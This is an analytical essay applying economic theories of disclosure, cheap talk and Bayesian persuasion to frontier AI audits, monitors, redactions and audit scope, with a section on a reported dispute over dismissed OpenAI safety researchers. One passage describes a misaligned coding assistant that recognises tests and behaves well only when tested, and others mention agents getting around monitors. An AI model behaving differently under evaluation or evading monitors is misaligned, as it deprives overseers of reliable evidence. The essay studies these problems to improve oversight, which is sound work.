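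The number of informed parties can also matter if they act on what they hear. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026), competing firms report private information to an intermediary, which sends back recommendations, and each firm then sets its own price. No rule can convey anything if the private information is about the firms' costs, but a rule can work if it is about demand for their products, provided the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. An auditor that collected confidential reports from rival developers and advised each of them how cautious to be would be in a similar position, and could not assume that a rule designed for one developer and one regulator would still work.

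An intermediary that cannot check what it hears also has to give something up to get honest reports. Corrao and Dai illustrate this with a platform that passes on a seller's claims to three buyers, two generalists and one specialist. Each will buy if the product seems at least one-third likely to suit them. Suppose the product has a one-in-five chance of suiting the specialist, and otherwise suits the generalists. If the seller talks to the buyers directly, it makes two sales.

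Under the best rule, the platform sends a vague message after two thirds of the reports that the product suits the specialist and one third of the reports that it suits generalists. All three buyers buy after the vague message. Otherwise the platform repeats the seller's report, and only the matching buyers buy. The seller averages 2.33 sales whichever report it makes, so it has no reason to lie. If the platform could verify the product itself, it could raise the average to 2.6. Corrao and Dai prove that such a shortfall is unavoidable whenever verification would improve on direct talk between seller and buyers. Here it arises because the platform must sometimes announce that the product is for specialists, which leaves the seller with one sale instead of three. The platform does so only to deter false reports, and would never have to if it could check the product.

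## Whether filtering would make frontier AI audits more accurate

A frontier auditor can run tests, so a filter could make its audits more accurate only if it led people to disclose information the tests would miss, such as an engineer's suspicion that agents have found a way around the monitor. That information would have to add more accuracy than the filter's blurring removes.

### Who informs, who filters and who decides

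The economists who built the models had branch managers, sellers and lobbyists in mind, so applying their work to AI audits takes some interpretation. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, do apply game theory to AI evaluations, but their strategic player is the AI under test, which may behave well because it recognises the test. For the people and organisations around an audit, at least three arrangements could fit the theory:

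| Who has the information | Who filters it | Who decides | What the filter would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The auditor | A regulator | The developer admits flaws that it would otherwise hide |
| The auditor | A go-between, such as a panel of other auditors | The developer | The auditor stops overstating findings to get a response |
| The developer's engineers | The auditor | The developer's board | Engineers report problems that they keep from their managers |

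The version in which the auditor informs the developer fits audits with non-binding findings. The developer cannot credibly promise how it will respond, and an auditor that wants more caution than the developer does is tempted to exaggerate. It might call a monitor that misses 15% of staged acts "critically unsafe" because it expects the developer to discount the warning. In principle, a go-between that sometimes softened such warnings might lead the auditor to describe its findings more honestly.

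But the developer owns the monitor and can repeat the tests, so it doesn't need to rely on how the auditor describes the results. The go-between could help only with facts that the developer can't check, such as how its monitoring compares with its rivals' confidential practices. METR had such facts after collecting evidence from four companies. The other two arrangements look more promising, because developers and their engineers know a good deal that an auditor would struggle to discover.

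### Keeping to a rule that everyone knows

In the safeguard game, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to relay an all clear. The scheme works only if the auditor follows the result of the toss, but American lawmakers are asking auditors for full disclosure. An auditor that stayed silent about an admitted flaw could not honestly certify that its report omitted nothing material, as the FRONTIER Act would require, or explain each deviation from the law, as Illinois will require.

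A court could also undo the filter by ordering the auditor to hand over its notes on a flaw the developer had disclosed, much as a judge ordered Capital One to produce its consultant's report. A developer that foresees this has little reason to trust the filter. The auditor could delete its notes, but then it would have nothing to show anyone who questioned its work.

The regulator also has to know the rule precisely. Suppose it believes that the auditor passes on 80% of all clears when the true share is 50%. If the auditor then stays silent, the regulator will put the chance that the safeguard is sound at one in six instead of one in three, and hold the model. A developer with a flawed safeguard then gets 0 for admitting the flaw and an average of 0.5 for lying, so it lies, and even an all clear becomes unreliable. Officials who handle a dozen reports a year could learn the rule, but most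 journalists and customers probably wouldn't.

A law that can bind the auditor to a rule can also bind the regulator. Suppose the law guarantees a conditional release to any developer that admits a flaw. The developer gets 2 for admitting the flaw and would get 1 for lying to obtain a full release, so it tells the truth. The regulator then averages 2.5, the most that any filter can achieve in this game, and knows exactly which safeguards need repair. A sensible legislature would not extend that guarantee to the most dangerous flaws. For ordinary ones, though, a promise of leniency seems better than a coin toss, because nobody has to hide anything.

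### What the auditor can check

The coin toss also assumes that the auditor must take the developer's word. Suppose instead that the auditor forwards everything, and that its tests expose a false report with probability *c*. An exposed developer faces a hold and a penalty of *F*. A developer with a flawed safeguard gets 0 if it admits the flaw and an average payoff of (1 − *c*) − *cF* if it lies, so it does at least as well by being honest when *c* is at least 1/(1 + *F*).

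If the penalty is worth 3, a one-in-four chance of exposure is enough to deter lying. The regulator then learns the truth every time and averages 3, compared with 2.25 under the coin toss. In this example, a fairly weak audit with a substantial penalty therefore does better than a perfect filter. Voluntary audits usually carry no fine, so the penalty would be embarrassment and perhaps some lost customers. If the penalty were worth only 0.25, the auditor would have to catch four lies in five.

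Whether a model is scheming is much harder to test. Apollo Research doubts that tests of a finished model can settle the question, and Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company that runs 1,000 tests on an AI coding assistant it considers equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in 1% of all tasks, whether or not anyone was testing it, a clean result would leave less than a 1 in 20,000 chance that the assistant was misaligned. But a misaligned assistant that can tell tests from real work can write secure code in every test, in which case a clean result leaves the chance of misalignment unchanged at 50%.

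As models get better at recognising tests, auditors will depend more on what the developer knows about training and internal use, so a filter might help with more questions. However, much of that knowledge is in training records and intermediate versions of the model, where an auditor with access can check it. If a developer refused that access and offered candour under a filter instead, the auditor would have weaker evidence.

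### When the only choice is to release or hold

When a regulator has to make a yes-or-no decision, an intermediary offers no gain over "long cheap talk", in which the developer and the regulator can exchange as many messages as they like before the regulator decides. This follows from a theorem that Arieli and colleagues proved for two actions.

In a simplified version of the argument, the only two actions are release and hold, so a developer choosing what to report cares only about how likely each report is to lead to a release. It gives the report most likely to do so if it wants a release, and the least likely if it prefers a hold. However detailed the developer's account is, the auditor learns only which outcome the developer wants.

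The regulator may be happy to let developers release or hold their models as they wish, because the models they want to release are mostly safe and the ones they want to hold are mostly not. The developer can then state its wish directly, and the auditor adds nothing. Or the regulator may want to overrule the developers who want to release, those who want to hold, or both. It then won't follow a message that gives those developers what they want, even if the message is blurred.

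Both outcomes appear in the safeguard game if the regulator can no longer grant a conditional release. Every developer then asks for a release, and the regulator averages 1.5 with or without an auditor. But if heavy liability for a public failure makes the developer prefer a hold when its safeguard is flawed, it will admit the flaw to the regulator directly. Liability alone then raises the regulator's average to 3.

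A filter therefore benefits a regulator only if the regulator has options between allowing a release and holding it, such as limiting release to certain customers or setting a deadline for repairs. These options are useful even without a filter, since a regulator that can only ban a model may hesitate to act on a moderate finding.

The theorem covers messages that cost nothing, but developers often spend money to look careful. A developer with a flawed monitor might pay for an impressive but useless test programme, as the branch manager in Whitmeyer's example buys equipment for a doomed branch. When messages are costly in this way, a filter can improve even a decision between two options. But Whitmeyer also proves that, in two-action games of this kind, the receiver does exactly as well with the best filter as it would by committing in advance to a decision rule. A regulator that publishes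 its decision rule and sticks to it would therefore gain nothing from adding the filter.

Having several auditors weakens the case for an intermediary in another way. Arieli and colleagues note that in games with at least three informed senders, the parties can reproduce an intermediary's rule by talking to one another. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want each developer to host several audit organisations, so in theory such a group could do without a filter. But the exchanges would be elaborate, and few auditors would want to conduct them.

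### A developer that wants release whatever the risk

A commercial developer might want to release every model as fully as possible, however safe or dangerous it is. According to Corrao and Dai's result, a filter does not help with such a developer, and changing the payoffs in the safeguard game shows why.

Suppose the developer values a full release at 2, a conditional release at 1 and a hold at 0, whether or not its safeguard works. Under the coin toss, a developer gets an average of 1.5 by reporting a sound safeguard and 1 by admitting a flaw, so every developer reports a sound safeguard. To remove this incentive to lie, the auditor would have to make the average the same for both reports. It could recommend a conditional release for every safeguard reported as sound, and a full release or a hold with equal probability for every one reported as flawed, so that the average was 1 either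 way. But if developers then reported honestly, the auditor would recommend full release only for flawed safeguards, and no regulator would follow that recommendation.

Corrao and Dai express the general condition as E[(*μ* − *p*)*v*] = 0, where *p* is the regulator's initial probability that the safeguard is sound, *μ* is its probability after hearing from the auditor, and *v* is what the developer gets. If the developer always does better when the regulator is more confident in the safeguard, *v* tends to be high when *μ* is above *p* and low when it is below. The average of (*μ* − *p*)*v* is then positive, and developers have a reason to lie. It can be zero only if *v* is the same after every message, and in this game that leaves the regulator with no information it can use.

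Filtering helps more when the regulator has to choose the type of safeguard. In Corrao and Dai's lobbying model, a policymaker wants to pick whichever of several active policies fits the facts, but keeps the status quo if it is too uncertain. The lobbyist has a favourite policy and dislikes the status quo. Similarly, a regulator might be unsure whether a model's main danger lies in biology or in hacking. It could release the model with biological safeguards, release it with cyber safeguards, or hold it until the danger was clearer. The developer might find the cyber safeguards cheaper but prefer either release to a hold. It would then want to steer the regulator toward cyber safeguards, but would also need the regulator to be fairly certain of one danger or the other. An intermediary can balance these two motives. Corrao and Dai find that an intermediary helps in more cases when choosing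 the wrong policy has worse consequences.

Real developers sometimes choose not to release a model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a new Astra model because it was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions, though no regulator had ordered the cancellation. The case suggests that a developer's own interests can make it cautious about an obvious defect. A filter would matter for less obvious defects, where the developer would mind a failure somewhat but not enough to disclose the risk voluntarily. Nobody knows how many defects fall into that range.

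### Whether people tell a confidential auditor more

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation have long been able to report mistakes confidentially, including their own, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

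NASA's filter follows a fixed, public rule, but unlike the coin toss, it obscures only who made the mistake, so a report of a near collision still describes a near collision. Reporters are also protected from penalties, which makes it hard to credit their candour to anonymity alone.

The US nuclear industry relies on confidentiality without anonymity. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends teams that include staff from other plants to review each plant, then gives the operator and the plant's managers the findings in confidence, without obscuring any details. Nuclear operators have a strong reason to help one another, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete more directly and might be slower to let a rival's engineers review them.

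Inside an AI company, employees' fear of managers may matter more than their fear of a regulator. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists self-censorship by employees as a practical obstacle to reviewing whether a developer follows its own safety framework. But it also cites evidence that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they had not shared with upper management. An auditor could see either reaction, depending largely on what employees think will happen to them if they speak openly.

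Some of the security measures that Homewood and colleagues recommend could make staff less willing to speak. Companies can log the files a reviewer reads, confine documents to a supervised room and escort reviewers around the site. These precautions address a real risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But an escort who sits in on an interview learns which engineer said what. A company can protect its files by logging access to them and still let reviewers interview staff in private.

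Removing an engineer's name gives little protection if only five people knew that the monitor was off for two weeks in May. The auditor can protect the engineer better by checking the monitor's uptime records in every audit. An engineer could then tell the auditor which weeks to look at, and the report would cite only the records. Managers could not tell whether anyone had spoken, and the finding would keep all its detail.

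Random noise can also protect individuals when many people are reporting, and survey researchers use a version of this method for embarrassing questions. Suppose an auditor asks 40 engineers whether they know of an unreported monitoring failure, and tells each to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" on heads and answer truthfully on tails. If 26 answer "yes", about 20 of them did so because their coin landed heads. The remaining 6 or so came from the roughly 20 engineers who answered truthfully, so roughly 30% of the engineers know of a failure.

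At that rate, an engineer who answered "yes" probably still knows nothing. The estimate is rough, since with 40 people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about 60%, but it could still help the auditor decide whether to look harder. The noise protects each person's answer and largely averages out across the group, whereas a filter on one developer's report about one model has no group to average over.

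### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that two of them had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

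Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. By his account, OpenAI put nothing in writing and did not specify what he had said or when, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

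Balesni said that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and KJZZ quotes his denial. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) cites the three researchers' open letter as saying that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the letter also says that the researchers coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email.

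OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express prints at length in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It agreed with the letter that models need to stay open to monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It gave no details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

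The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the same sensitive information or breaching the researchers' privacy. The researchers may also have followed the working norms of the time and learned too late that the company had changed them. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders had not seen the investigation's results.

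Later audits may depend more on what the remaining employees believe than on which account is true. CNBC (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that someone will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is a second-hand report from a party to the dispute. Still, an engineer who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information cannot tell what employees are allowed to disclose, or whether telling an assessor about the outage in May would be treated as helpful or as grounds for dismissal.

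Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. In November, OpenAI announced an agreement with METR, which counts against that fear, at least in its strongest form. But an engineer who is not on Apollo's list of approved contacts still cannot approach the assessors without OpenAI finding out.

Filtering the auditor's report would not have helped any of these people, because the dispute was about their conversations with outsiders, not about anything an auditor had published. Written rules would help more. In them, the developer could list what staff may tell an auditor without asking permission, promise not to punish anyone who keeps to the list, and let someone outside the management chain judge alleged breaches. With these rules, OpenAI could have kept its investigation private and still shown its staff that an outsider had checked the result.

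### Blurring a rare and severe warning

In the safeguard game, a conditional release is worth 2 to the regulator when the safeguard is flawed. If the flaw were more dangerous, it would be worth less, say *x*. A regulator that hears nothing from the auditor will then impose conditions instead of a hold only if the auditor forwards at most (*x* − 1)/2 of the all clears. That limit is half at *x* = 2, a quarter at *x* = 1.5, and zero at *x* = 1, where the filter is useless. A flaw that could help someone build a biological weapon may leave no tolerable middle option, which returns the regulator to the two-action case.

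Whitmeyer's filter fails for a related reason. One in five of the branches it labels "fine" is doomed. The chief operating officer can accept this because the example treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If keeping a doomed branch open were more than four times as bad as closing a viable one, the officer would do better to close every branch labelled "fine", and the label would serve no purpose. For catastrophic AI risks, the ratio could be far higher than four.

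A filter can also withhold what the auditor already knew. Suppose 100 models have severe flaws, and the auditor's own tests find 60 of them. Developers disclose the flaws in 4 of the other 40 if the auditor reports everything, and in 20 if it reports only half. These numbers are invented, and they assume a large gain in candour.

| What the auditor passes to the regulator | Severe flaws the auditor knows of | Severe flaws the regulator hears of |
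|---|---|---|
| Everything | 64 | 64 |
| A random half of everything | 80 | 40 |
| Everything it found, and a random half of what developers volunteered | 80 | 70 |

Blurring everything makes the audit much less accurate for the regulator, although the auditor is better informed. Blurring only the volunteered flaws gives the regulator 6 more. But the auditor would know of 10 severe flaws it had not reported to the regulator, and if one of them led to deaths, it could hardly defend its silence by saying that a coin toss had decided it. Leniency would be easier to defend. If a reduced fine for prompt admissions led developers to volunteer the same 20 flaws, the regulator would hear of all 80.

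An auditor that adopts a filter should therefore exempt some findings from it, however much candour the filter might bring:

- Immediate danger to people, or an attack that is still under way. The organisations under attack need the warning as much as the regulator does.
- Anything the auditor established through its own tests or from records it could check. The developer's candour played no part in these findings, so blurring them gains nothing.
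- Evidence that someone falsified records, misled the auditor or punished an employee for speaking to it. Concealing this would make the same conduct safer next time.
- A serious flaw that the developer has left open past an agreed deadline.
- Limits on the auditor's access, which readers need in order to judge everything else in the report.

The auditor may still have to remove names and working attack methods from such findings before they reach the public. The information left for a filter is mostly minor and hard to verify, such as near misses, engineers' private doubts and guesses about where a monitor is weak. An auditor could reasonably promise to report these only as totals across many people or several months, provided it follows up the serious ones itself.

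## What readers can infer from silence, redaction and chosen scope

An auditor can check test results, logs and training records, unlike the unsupported claims in the theory of cheap talk. A developer can't easily falsify a log, but it can withhold the log, redact part of a report, or agree to an audit only of the systems it trusts. Readers then have to judge what the omission means.

### Why silence can give a developer away

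Suppose the quality of a safeguard is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer has test results that show the number exactly. It can publish or withhold the results but cannot alter them, and it wants readers to think as well of the safeguard as possible. If readers assumed that a silent developer was average, they would rate its safeguard 0.5, and every developer with a better result would publish. Those still silent would then average 0.25, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would do better to publish too. That would lower the average of the rest to 0.125, and so on, until only a developer at 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

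The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this argument, known as unravelling, in separate papers in 1981. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) covers what sellers with verifiable information withhold and how rational buyers respond.

Readers would learn nothing from such a developer's unverifiable claims, even if the claims passed through a filter. When the evidence can be checked, readers can learn everything, because developers with good results can prove them and readers can identify the others by their silence.

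Unravelling requires readers to know that the results exist and to be suspicious of silence, though. If one reader in five took silence to mean average quality and the others reasoned correctly, a developer that cared about its average reputation would hide any result below about 0.17.

### When readers don't know whether evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered why company managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors may not know whether the manager has the information.

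The safeguard example shows how much a developer can hide behind this doubt. Let *p* be the chance that a developer has results, and *x* the level below which it hides them. A share 1 − *p* of developers have no results, and their safeguards average 0.5. A further share *px* are hiding results that average *x*/2. Readers can't tell these two groups apart, so they give every silent developer the average of both. A developer whose result is exactly *x* must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, which means that

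*px*²/2 + (1 − *p*)*x* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.

The solution is *x* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that a developer has results | It hides results below | Share of developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even a small doubt about whether results exist therefore lets developers hide many bad results. When readers are 90% sure that results exist, they will still rate a silent developer at 0.24, even if its actual result is 0.05. They also give 0.24 to developers that never ran the test, whose safeguards average 0.5. Those developers would benefit if an auditor could confirm that they had no results to withhold.

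Outsiders rarely know which internal tests an AI developer has run, so Dye's case probably describes frontier AI better than pure unravelling does. If an audit of the hypothetical monitor gives no miss rate for harmful steps that one agent hands to another, readers can't tell whether the developer measured the rate and disliked the result or never thought to measure it.

A developer can also deliberately leave readers in doubt by not running a test whose result it might have to publish. The auditor's best response is to run the test. Failing that, the auditor can report that the developer had the means to run it and chose not to.

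### Refusals and redactions

An auditor working inside the company often knows whether the evidence exists. If its terms of engagement allow it to report that the developer has a log and declined to show it, readers don't have to guess whether the log exists.

Such a rule helps even if the auditor misses some refusals. Suppose half of all developers have results, and the auditor detects and reports half of the refusals to disclose them. A developer then hides only results below 0.30, instead of those below 0.41. If the auditor reports nine refusals in ten, the cut-off falls to 0.09. Developers with no results also benefit, because silence without a reported refusal becomes less suspicious. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* reaches a similar conclusion about company shares, that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether they have received information.

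Readers will find it harder to interpret a refused attestation, in which a developer declines to confirm something an auditor heard informally. OpenAI lets Apollo report such refusals. But a developer might refuse because the fact is damaging, or because its lawyers refuse all such requests. Readers can distinguish these explanations only if they also know what the developer did confirm. If it confirmed a monitor's uptime for ten months of the year but refused for May and June, the refusals suggest that the facts for those two months are damaging. If it refused for all twelve months, readers learn little about any one month, though they learn a good deal about the auditor's access. An auditor should therefore publish the confirmations along with the refusals, at least as a count for each subject.

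An auditor who writes that the developer would not confirm a two-week outage in May has more or less published the outage, and may have exposed the engineer who mentioned it. The developer could reasonably complain that this defeats the purpose of an attestation rule. Writing "The developer declined to confirm the monitor's uptime in the second quarter" is fairer to the developer and the engineer, and a regulator can still see what to ask for.

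With a marked redaction, readers know that the material exists but not why the developer removed it. Doubt about the reason has the same effect as doubt about whether a result exists. Suppose every developer has a result and, with probability 1 − *p*, a legitimate reason to redact it that doesn't depend on what the result shows. The equation for *x* does not change. If half of all results qualify for redaction, developers can hide other results below 0.41 among the legitimate redactions. If only a tenth qualify, they can hide those below 0.24.

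There is a strong argument for a short list of permitted grounds for redaction, such as the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, and against a general exception for commercially sensitive material. Dye defines proprietary information as any information whose disclosure might alter the firm's future earnings, which shows how broad that exception could be. A monitor's miss rate would qualify, especially a high one, since customers are more likely to leave over it. A ban on removing findings merely because they are unfavourable does not help much if nearly all unfavourable findings count as commercially sensitive.

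An auditor that has read the full text can give readers some of the information lost to redaction. Charnock and colleagues would also require a developer to give the auditor a specific reason for denying it information. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and published its opinion of the scope of the redactions and of Anthropic's public reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR had seen five passages that were missing from the public version of another Anthropic report.

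A count of missing passages doesn't tell readers whether any of them mattered. Lucas Sato of METR was more specific about an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, writing that the public version left out details and wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers must still trust METR's judgement, but they can consider whether material of that sort could have changed the conclusions.

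### A scope that misleads without a false statement

A developer that can choose the test may be able to persuade readers without hiding any results. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must then report the full outcome to the judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases, but the prosecutor can design one that leads to convictions in 60%, even though the judge knows exactly how it works.

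The same numbers apply to the invented monitor. Suppose that out of 100 monitors, 30 are sound, 40 miss harmful acts by a single agent, and 30 miss only acts that one agent hands to another. A regulator allows release only if a monitor is at least 50% likely to be sound. Without a test, it can't tell the monitors apart, so each is 30% likely to be sound and the regulator allows no releases.

Suppose the developer proposes a test that covers only acts by single agents. The 40 monitors that miss such acts fail, and the other 60 pass. Half of those 60 are sound, and the regulator releases them all. The developer therefore gets release 60% of the time, although only 30% of monitors of this type are sound. Every published result is true. The regulator would allow release even if the report stated that nobody tested handovers, because it has correctly worked out that a monitor that passes has a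 50% chance of being sound.

This test does not make the regulator's decisions more accurate overall. The regulator releases 30 sound monitors and 30 unsound ones and holds back 40 unsound ones, so it is right 70 times in 100. It would also have been right 70 times if it had held back all 100 monitors without any testing. If the test had included handovers, the regulator would have been right every time.

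In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, no honest test can get more than 60 of the 100 monitors released at these odds. If a stricter regulator demanded 75% confidence, that limit would fall to 40, and the developer would have to propose a test that exposed more of the unsound monitors.

The model also suggests that readers should trust a failure on a developer's chosen test more than a pass. The developer's best test never fails a sound safeguard, since that would cost it a release for no benefit. It also passes as many unsound safeguards as the regulator will tolerate. (Real tests make accidental errors, so an actual failure is not quite proof.)

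A developer has no reason to be tested if the regulator or the public already trusts it enough to allow release. If the regulator had started out 60% confident, it would have allowed release, and an honest test could only have put that release at risk. When audits are voluntary, the developers that the public trusts most may therefore be the least interested in a thorough one.

The prosecutor's best test reports an innocent defendant as guilty exactly three times in seven, and it may be hard to design an audit that precisely. In *Explainable Information Design*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) question how anyone could credibly commit to a randomised rule, and show that other optimal rules can be absurd. In one example, a school does best by giving an A to its strongest students and a few of its very weakest. But they also prove that, in the settings they study, a designer limited to cut-offs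 on a single scale can always get at least half of what it would get without that limit. The monitor's developer doesn't need to randomise either, because it only has to choose a scope that sounds reasonable.

Medical researchers often have to register a trial before they enrol anyone. A similar public register of AI audits would make it hard to hide a bad result, because readers would know that the test had taken place, so unravelling would apply. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that once readers know which test the sender chose, the sender gains nothing from being allowed to withhold the result. But registration does not prevent a developer from choosing a weak test, so a register that listed only the single-agent test would have changed nothing in the example.

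It would help if the register also showed the scope the auditor had asked for. OpenAI acknowledged in November that METR's embedded assessment was narrower than METR had proposed, so readers at least knew that someone with relevant expertise wanted to examine more. It would be better still if the auditor could extend the scope. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a surprise witness can spoil the prosecutor's plan, because the prosecutor must report that testimony too. An auditor who is allowed to stage a few handovers after seeing the monitor at work has the same effect, and would expose the 30 monitors that the agreed test missed.

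Timing is also part of scope. Charnock and colleagues distinguish assessments that the developer schedules from periodic, incident-triggered and unannounced ones. A developer that picks the date can hold the assessment after it finishes repairs or before it gives its agents new tools.

A known scope can also change what the developer fixes. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model an auditor that adds random noise to its published harm statistics to protect individuals' privacy. The auditor divides its accuracy and follow-up capacity among harms, and the developer sees this division before deciding which harms to focus its repairs on.

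In one example, three harms start out equally large, but the first matters three times as much as each of the others. When the auditor moves most of its attention to the first, the developer roughly doubles its effort there and cuts its effort on the other two by about 70%. The first harm falls from 0.84 to 0.69, and each of the others rises from 0.84 to 0.95. Total harm falls by about 5% if the first harm is given triple weight, but rises slightly if all three are weighted equally. Burnat and Davidson stress that the effect varies from case to case. An auditor that can't examine everything should concentrate on the gravest dangers, though the developer may then neglect the rest.

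Hiding the individual tests removes some of this incentive. Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot in August in which an outside evaluator could not see the weights of its Gemini model and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. A developer in that position can't train its model on the questions. It may still know the general subject, and if it agreed to the subject, it could have chosen a safe one. Afterwards, an auditor could publish the categories it tested and keep the exact prompts secret.

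### Marking down silence or giving a best estimate

An auditor that gives scores must decide how to score a developer when evidence is missing. Buck Shlegeris considers two options, and both have drawbacks. A best guess rewards a developer for hiding bad evidence, while a worst-case score is easy to dismiss as uninformed. He thinks this dismissal is especially persuasive to the company's own employees, who can compare the score with what they know.

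Some Google DeepMind staff reacted that way to AI Lab Watch's low security rating for Google. The project's founder, Stein-Perlman (2025), based his scorecard on public information about what companies were doing. In a July 2025 copy, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek each scored 0% for planning for dangerous capabilities. A company with an excellent unpublished plan would presumably have scored about the same as one with no plan.

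To see what each approach does in the safeguard example, suppose again that half of all developers have results and that they care only about the auditor's score.

| Score when evidence is missing | Results that developers hide | True average of the developers without published evidence | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the average of all developers | Below 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.08 too high |
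| 0.41, allowing for what developers hide | Below 0.41 | 0.41 | None on average |
| 0, the worst case | None | 0.5 | 0.5 too low |

Readers making a sound best estimate already rate silent developers slightly lower, because some may be hiding something, but this doesn't stop developers from hiding bad results. If readers assume the worst instead, developers have reason to publish every result, but the assumption becomes less accurate as more of them publish. Once every developer with evidence has published, the silent ones have none, and their safeguards are average rather than poor. The Google DeepMind staff who objected to the rating may have been seeing this kind of error.

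The auditor could publish both a worst-case score of 0 and a best estimate for each silent developer. If only the worst-case score affected developers, all those with results would publish them, and the auditor could accurately estimate 0.5 for those without results. But if customers and officials used only the best estimate, developers would go back to hiding results below 0.41. When a developer cares equally about both numbers, it hides results below about 0.22, and the correct best estimate for a silent developer is 0.43.

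Publishing both a worst-case score and a best estimate is better than publishing the estimate alone, as long as some decision depends on the worst-case score. A regulator could use that score to decide whether to attach conditions to a release, and a large customer could use it to decide whether to buy. Someone assessing the danger of the industry as a whole should use the best estimate. If three developers in four refused to show their logs, treating all three as having no working monitor would probably exaggerate the danger.

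Developers will quote the better number in their advertising, while critics will quote the worse one. The auditor can reduce the confusion by giving the worse number a plain name, such as "what the developer has demonstrated", so that readers don't mistake it for a forecast. The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, separates disclosure from quality in this way. One entry records that Google cited security reasons for not describing the public datasets it used for training, and includes no guess about their quality.

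The auditor also has to decide which gaps deserve a penalty. AI Lab Watch could use only public information, and Google may have had a good reason to keep its security arrangements private, since attackers could use the details. A developer has fewer reasons to withhold evidence from an auditor bound to secrecy. Assuming the worst is therefore fairer when a developer has refused to show evidence to an embedded auditor than when it has only declined to publish it. If the developer showed the auditor the evidence but redacted it from the public report, the auditor should score what it saw.

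## How to word uncertain results so that readers can use them

Even a fully published result can mislead readers who don't know how precise it is. The invented monitor missed 30 of 194 staged acts, about 15%, but another 194 acts of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 11% to 21%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends such an interval for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may not be better.

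This is measurement error, which is unintentional and which the auditor can reduce by running more tests. An auditor can also add noise on purpose, as the intermediaries in the economic models do when they withhold some good news at random. *Hashmarks*, a proposal for testing models on dangerous subjects without revealing the answers, describes another such method, differential privacy, which adds noise to data to protect individuals while preserving the overall pattern.

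Suppose the auditor hides the monitor's exact miss rate by adding a random number between −5 and +5 percentage points, and publishes 18%. If it reports only the usual margin for sampling error, about 5 points either side, readers will be too confident, because sampling error and the added noise together give a margin of nearly 8 points. If it publishes 13% next quarter, readers may credit the developer with an improvement that came from the auditor's random numbers.

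Readers also need to know why a figure is uncertain, because the remedies differ. If the auditor ran few tests, a regulator should ask for more. If the auditor added noise to protect privacy, a more exact figure already exists and the regulator should ask to see it. An auditor that called this added noise "measurement uncertainty" would hide that option. One that attributed the uncertainty from running few tests to privacy noise would wrongly imply that a more exact figure exists. The auditor can avoid both mistakes by stating the number of tests and, separately, the size of any noise it added.

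### Three time horizons for one model

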